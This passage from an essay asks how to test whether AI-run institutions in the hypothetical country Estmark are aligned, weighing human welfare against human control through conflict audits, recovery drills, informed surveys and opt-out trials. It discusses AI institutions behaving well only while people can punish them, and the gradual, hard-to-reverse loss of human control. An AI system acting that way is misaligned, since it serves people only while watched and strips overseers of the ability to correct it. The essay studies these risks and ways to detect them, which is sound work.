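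The test can also understate how much control people have. Many democracies deliberately make it hard for a bare majority to get its way. If institutions ignored a mandate with 52% support but followed one with 80%, people would still have a good deal of control.

### Cases where serving people costs something

Institutions that follow people's decisions today might stop looking after people who can no longer enforce those decisions. This depends partly on why the institutions serve people now. Human welfare may be one of their aims, meaning they would give up some of their other aims for it. Or it may be a by-product of other aims, as when an insurer pays for safe care because complications are expensive.

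Designers of AI assistants have a similar problem when they infer people's goals from their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an assistant interpreting Alice's choice of food. The assistant should look for healthier kinds of ice cream if ice cream is what she enjoys, but cook vegetables more often if she enjoys those. The usual methods of learning goals from choices can't separate what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means to something else, and the paper shows that confusing the two can lead to very bad results.

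To learn what an institution aims for, we need cases where people's wishes conflict with its other aims. Suppose a new drug gives kidney patients four more years of life, and they want it, but those extra years cost the insurer more than the patients pay in premiums. If the insurer serves people only as a by-product, it has no reason to offer the drug. Auditors could collect a hundred such cases from an institution's records. For each case, they would decide which option served people better before checking which one the institution chose. They would then count how often the institution followed people's wishes and what it gave up to do so.

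The hospital closures went ahead against voters' wishes, which is strong evidence about control, but they are almost no evidence about the insurer's motive. Patients lived longer and the insurer got the safe care it was looking for, so an insurer of either kind would have acted the same way.

An institution may also pass for the wrong reason. It might offer the drug because it fears regulators or bad publicity, and that reason would disappear if people lost the power to punish it. It might also avoid awkward cases by never funding research into expensive drugs. Finally, a pass is evidence only about losses of the size that the auditors found, since an insurer that gives up 1% of its income for its patients might not give up 40%.

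### How much can rising welfare reveal about motive?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change our minds. Let $A$ mean that Estmark's institutions hold human welfare as an aim, $B$ that they serve it as a by-product, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The evidence matters only to the extent that one explanation makes it more likely than the other does.

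All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose we start at even odds. Institutions that aim at welfare would produce rising welfare with a probability of 0.9. Institutions that serve it as a by-product would do so with a probability of 0.8, since a growing economy tends to help people either way. After seeing welfare rise, the probability that the institutions aim at it is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

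So the improvement in people's lives raises the probability that the institutions aim at welfare from 50% to 53%. Suppose they also pass the conflict test, which they would pass with probability 0.9 if they aimed at welfare and 0.2 if they didn't. The probability that they aim at welfare then rises to about 84%. If they fail the test, it falls to about 12%.

Estmark's twenty good years are closer to one observation than to twenty. If an insurer served its patients in year six because safe care was cheap, it probably did so in year seven for the same reason. Treating each year as separate evidence would wrongly take us from 50% to 91% without any conflict test.

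The 84% depends heavily on two assumptions. If institutions that serve welfare as a by-product would pass the conflict test 60% of the time, perhaps because they knew auditors were watching, the probability after a pass would be only 63%. And someone who accepted Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions have served people because they needed them might start at 10% instead of 50%. With the original pass rates, rising welfare and a pass would then raise that person's estimate to 36%.

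Even knowing for certain that the institutions meant well would not settle whether Estmark is aligned. A welfarist would have more reason to expect welfare to last, but a supporter of control could still object that nobody could change the institutions.

### Taking a function back

People who have little control today may still be able to regain it. A recovery drill measures how difficult that would be. At short notice, the staff of one region would have to run its ambulances without the AI systems that normally do it, until they met a standard that parliament had set beforehand. Observers would record how long this took, how much it cost and any harm to patients.

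Repeated drills are more informative than a single drill. Suppose the staff needed 6 weeks in year five, 12 weeks in year eight and 24 weeks in year eleven, while welfare rose throughout and nobody noticed any loss of control in daily life. The recovery time would be doubling every three years, and at that rate would pass two years soon after year seventeen. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for armed forces. It warns that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before it is gone, and proposes that long-term studies or methods like time-series forecasting might detect the decline earlier.

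A real attempt to regain control would probably go worse than the drill. During a drill, AI systems elsewhere would still pay the staff, deliver the drugs and run the power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. A region could also borrow doctors from its neighbours, which a whole country could not do. The institutions would also have little reason to resist a drill, because they would get the function back afterwards. But a country would spend far more in a real emergency than on a drill, so a slow drill doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

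### Asking people who know the alternative

To find out whether informed people approve, the country could draw 1,000 citizens by lot and show them what votes change, including the 93% and 91% figures. Supporters and opponents of the AI-run institutions would argue their cases. The citizens would then say whether they wanted to keep the arrangement or end it and accept a stated loss.

Some respondents should have lived elsewhere. Immigrants and emigrants have, but they chose to move to or from Estmark, so neither group is typical. A lottery would again help. Estmark could ask for volunteers to spend two years in a country where votes still changed policy, send half at random, and later compare the two groups' answers. The result would favour Estmark if a large majority of those who had lived under both systems wanted to keep Estmark's arrangement, and still did a year later.

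Their approval could still be distorted in the three ways that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude. A citizen of Estmark might not know how little effect her vote has, might have absorbed her views on government from AI-run broadcasters, or might let an assistant fill in the survey. The organisers can supply the figures and keep assistants out of the room, but they can't easily undo the effects of twenty years of broadcasting.

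They also have to allow time for people to change their minds. Sharma and colleagues could confirm that a conversation had harmed someone only if signs of harm appeared in it, so they would have missed any later regret. A survey that asks people only once would miss it too. Life abroad may also affect people's answers for reasons unrelated to government. A volunteer who spent two years missing her family and waiting to see worse doctors might vote for Estmark only because she wants her family and better doctors back.

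### Letting people leave

Counting the people who leave a country isn't enough to tell whether people are happy there, because unhappy people may stay for lack of money, permission or anywhere to go. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when the government closed the border in Berlin. Far fewer left afterwards because of the closure, not because they had become happier.

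A better test would be to let some towns leave the health system. Estmark could pick ten of its forty towns at random and offer each its share of national health spending, the right to hire its own doctors, and a loan from a bank that Estmark's AI systems don't run. Researchers would record how many towns accepted, how their residents were living five years later, and whether the health system changed how it operated to keep the others. If towns could leave and their residents still lived well, people would have a form of control that their votes didn't provide, and a town's decision to stay would be some evidence that its residents approved of the system.

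That evidence would be weak if the alternative were poor, since a town might stay only because no good doctors would work for it if it left. If every neighbouring country had the same kind of institutions, people who emigrated would still live under them. Leaving can also reduce the control of those who stay. If the most dissatisfied towns left first, the remaining voters would have fewer allies in trying to change the health system.

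| Result | Meaning for a welfarist definition | Meaning for a control-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct follows a new mandate | People can fix mistakes, so welfare is safer | Evidence of alignment |
| Conduct does not follow | No verdict yet, but more risk later | Evidence of misalignment |
| Institutions accept losses to serve people | Welfare is more likely to last | Little, unless people could have insisted |
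| Institutions refuse to accept losses | Welfare may end when it stops being useful to them | People need control more, but may not have it |
| Drills are quick and cheap | A failure would be temporary | People have control in reserve |
| Drills are slow or costly | A failure could last for decades | Control is lost or nearly lost |
| Informed people approve | A gain on a desire theory, neutral for a hedonist | Not enough without control |
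| Informed people disapprove | A loss on a desire theory | The lost control is also unwanted |
| People can leave and live well | Those who stay are probably well off | Some control, mostly outside national politics |
| People cannot leave | Contentment is harder to interpret | One more route to control is closed |

### Some tests have a deadline

Most of these tests depend on something a country loses as it hands over decisions. A drill needs staff who still know the work. A survey needs people who remember another system or can live under one. Auditors need records they can understand without the institution's own AI. If people eventually lose the expertise to challenge AI decisions, as Sahoo expects, nobody will be able to audit properly either.

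The mandate test would remain available the longest, because people keep the legal right to issue mandates. But in year twenty it would only confirm a loss they might not be able to reverse.

A harder problem is that the most informative version of the conflict test is possible only when people can no longer act on a bad result. While people can punish an institution, it may behave well only to avoid punishment. Once they can't, good behaviour would be much better evidence that it aims at their welfare.

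How often a country tests itself also matters. Suppose a loss of control becomes detectable three years before it becomes irreversible. Even a perfect test would miss that window 40% of the time if the country ran it every five years, but would never miss it if the country ran it every year.

Detection is useful only if people can respond. Since no finite period of observation can prove a loss permanent, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance of detecting a specified danger in time and the chance of intervening successfully after detection. With tests every five years, Estmark has a 60% chance of detecting the loss in time. If it then had a 50% chance of reversing the loss, its overall chance of avoiding a permanent loss would be only 30%. Testing every year would raise that chance to 50%, and raising it further would require better means of intervention.

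### What would remain

Suppose Estmark ran every test for sixty years and both sides accepted the results. The tests show that new mandates change nothing and that reclaiming the health system would take decades. They also show that the institutions have repeatedly accepted large losses for people's sake, and that nine out of ten informed citizens approve, including those who have lived elsewhere.

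Some writers treat living well without control as a possible goal. The essay *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* describes two ways to live alongside AI systems far more capable than people, which are to keep effective control or to accept that people won't control the future and try to make it good for them anyway. It describes the second option as extremely hard, especially if people lose control by accident, but not impossible.

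A welfarist would call this Estmark aligned, but a supporter of control would not. Both would have the facts right and their predictions would be compatible, so another sixty years of tests would not settle the disagreement. They would still disagree about how many years of life it is worth giving up to have votes that work.

The facts would also leave open how much approval is enough. One citizen in ten still objects, and a study can't determine whether that objection should outweigh the approval of the other nine.

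### Definitions that join welfare and control

One response is to include both welfare and control in the definition of alignment. The table compares four ways of doing this with the two original definitions. "Control lost" means that people have little control now and no realistic way to regain it.

| Definition | Welfare high, control kept | Welfare high, control lost | Welfare low, control kept | Welfare low, control lost |
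|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarist | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Control-based | Aligned, if control is enough | Misaligned | Aligned, if control is enough | Misaligned |
| Minimum levels of both | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Weighted sum | Aligned | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Misaligned |
| Revocable delegation with informed endorsement | Aligned, if informed people approve | Misaligned | Aligned only if informed people approve | Misaligned |
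| Two separate reports | Good on both | Good on welfare, bad on control | Bad on welfare, good on control | Bad on both |

Under the minimum-levels definition, AI systems are aligned only if welfare and control are each above a set level. This handles the extreme cases well, since a ruler whose machines starve a minority fails on welfare and Estmark fails on control. But it treats all failures alike, so Estmark gets the same verdict as a country where people are starving and powerless.

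Somebody also has to set the minimums. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that scientists can't observe people's interests directly, though they can collect data on what people believe is good for them and on what makes lives go well. Such data might support a minimum for nutrition or pain. It is harder to see what would support a minimum of 0.30 for control rather than 0.20, and two nearly identical countries could fall on either side of it, so that only one counted as aligned. A minimum for welfare would also fail a poor country whose AI systems were doing everything they could for it, unless the minimum took account of what was possible there.

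**A weighted sum.** If $W$ is a score for welfare, $C$ a score for control and $w$ the weight on welfare, the total is

$$S = wW + (1-w)C$$

A weighted sum of welfare and control, with weight $w$ on welfare and $1-w$ on control, allows degrees of alignment and makes every trade-off explicit. Suppose that high scores are 0.9, low scores are 0.1, and a country needs 0.6 to count as aligned. A country with high welfare and low control passes if $w$ is at least 0.625, and one with low welfare and high control passes if $w$ is at most 0.375. At any weight in between, a country must score high on both, so the sum gives the same verdicts in these four cases as requiring a minimum level of each.

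One drawback of combining welfare and control into a single total is that the weights decide the cases people disagree about, and we can't determine the right weights from the evidence. The total can also hide a large change. If Estmark's welfare score rose from 0.45 to 0.93 while its control score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, an equally weighted total would stay at 0.475.

**Revocable delegation with informed endorsement.** This definition lets AI systems run as much as people like, provided that people can take the power back within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, and that they approve of the arrangement when they understand it. It requires people to control the rules but not each decision, so it can accept a central bank. It would also accept Estmark even if votes there currently changed almost nothing, provided that informed people approved and could restore their influence within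 five years for 2% of national income. A minimum level of control based only on today's votes would reject Estmark in that case.

Sharma and colleagues give this approach some support by treating deference to AI as neither good nor bad in itself, and most worrying without informed consent or adequate safeguards. Its main weakness is that welfare counts only through people's approval. A well-informed majority could endorse an arrangement that was cruel to a minority. A religious community might knowingly refuse AI medicine and accept shorter lives, and its AI systems would count as aligned under this definition, though not to a welfarist. The country also has to keep paying for drills, spare staff and repeated surveys, and rivals that stop paying may grow faster.

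Chin and colleagues' account of control offers another way to connect welfare and control. Since being in control includes reliably getting what one wants, people who want good lives and can't get them are not fully in control. Low welfare with full control would then be rare, occurring mainly where people want something other than their own welfare or where good lives aren't attainable. Estmark's voters would still lack control over hospitals, because whenever they got what they wanted, it would have happened anyway. However, Chin and colleagues define control here, not alignment. They make the alignment of a system's parts one of the conditions for control, whereas a control-based definition of alignment makes control a condition for alignment. Their definition also doesn't rule out cruel goals.

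**Two separate reports.** The last option is to give up on a single verdict. Each year Estmark would publish one report on welfare and another on control, including the results of its drills. Sienicki and Sienicki think that separate measures may be more informative than one score, because economic benefit, oversight, people's ability to contest decisions and the capacity to recover can move in different directions. The reports could be useful even if people didn't agree on how to weigh welfare against control. A welfarist and a supporter of control could read the same figures and see where they disagreed.

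But a minister couldn't decide from the reports alone whether to let an AI system take over the courts when that would improve welfare but reduce control. She would have to weigh the two herself, perhaps without explaining how, and she could quote the report that suited her and leave out the rest. Parliament could limit her discretion by forbidding any further delegation once recovery drills took longer than two years. That rule would set a minimum level of control, and parliament would have to justify choosing two years.
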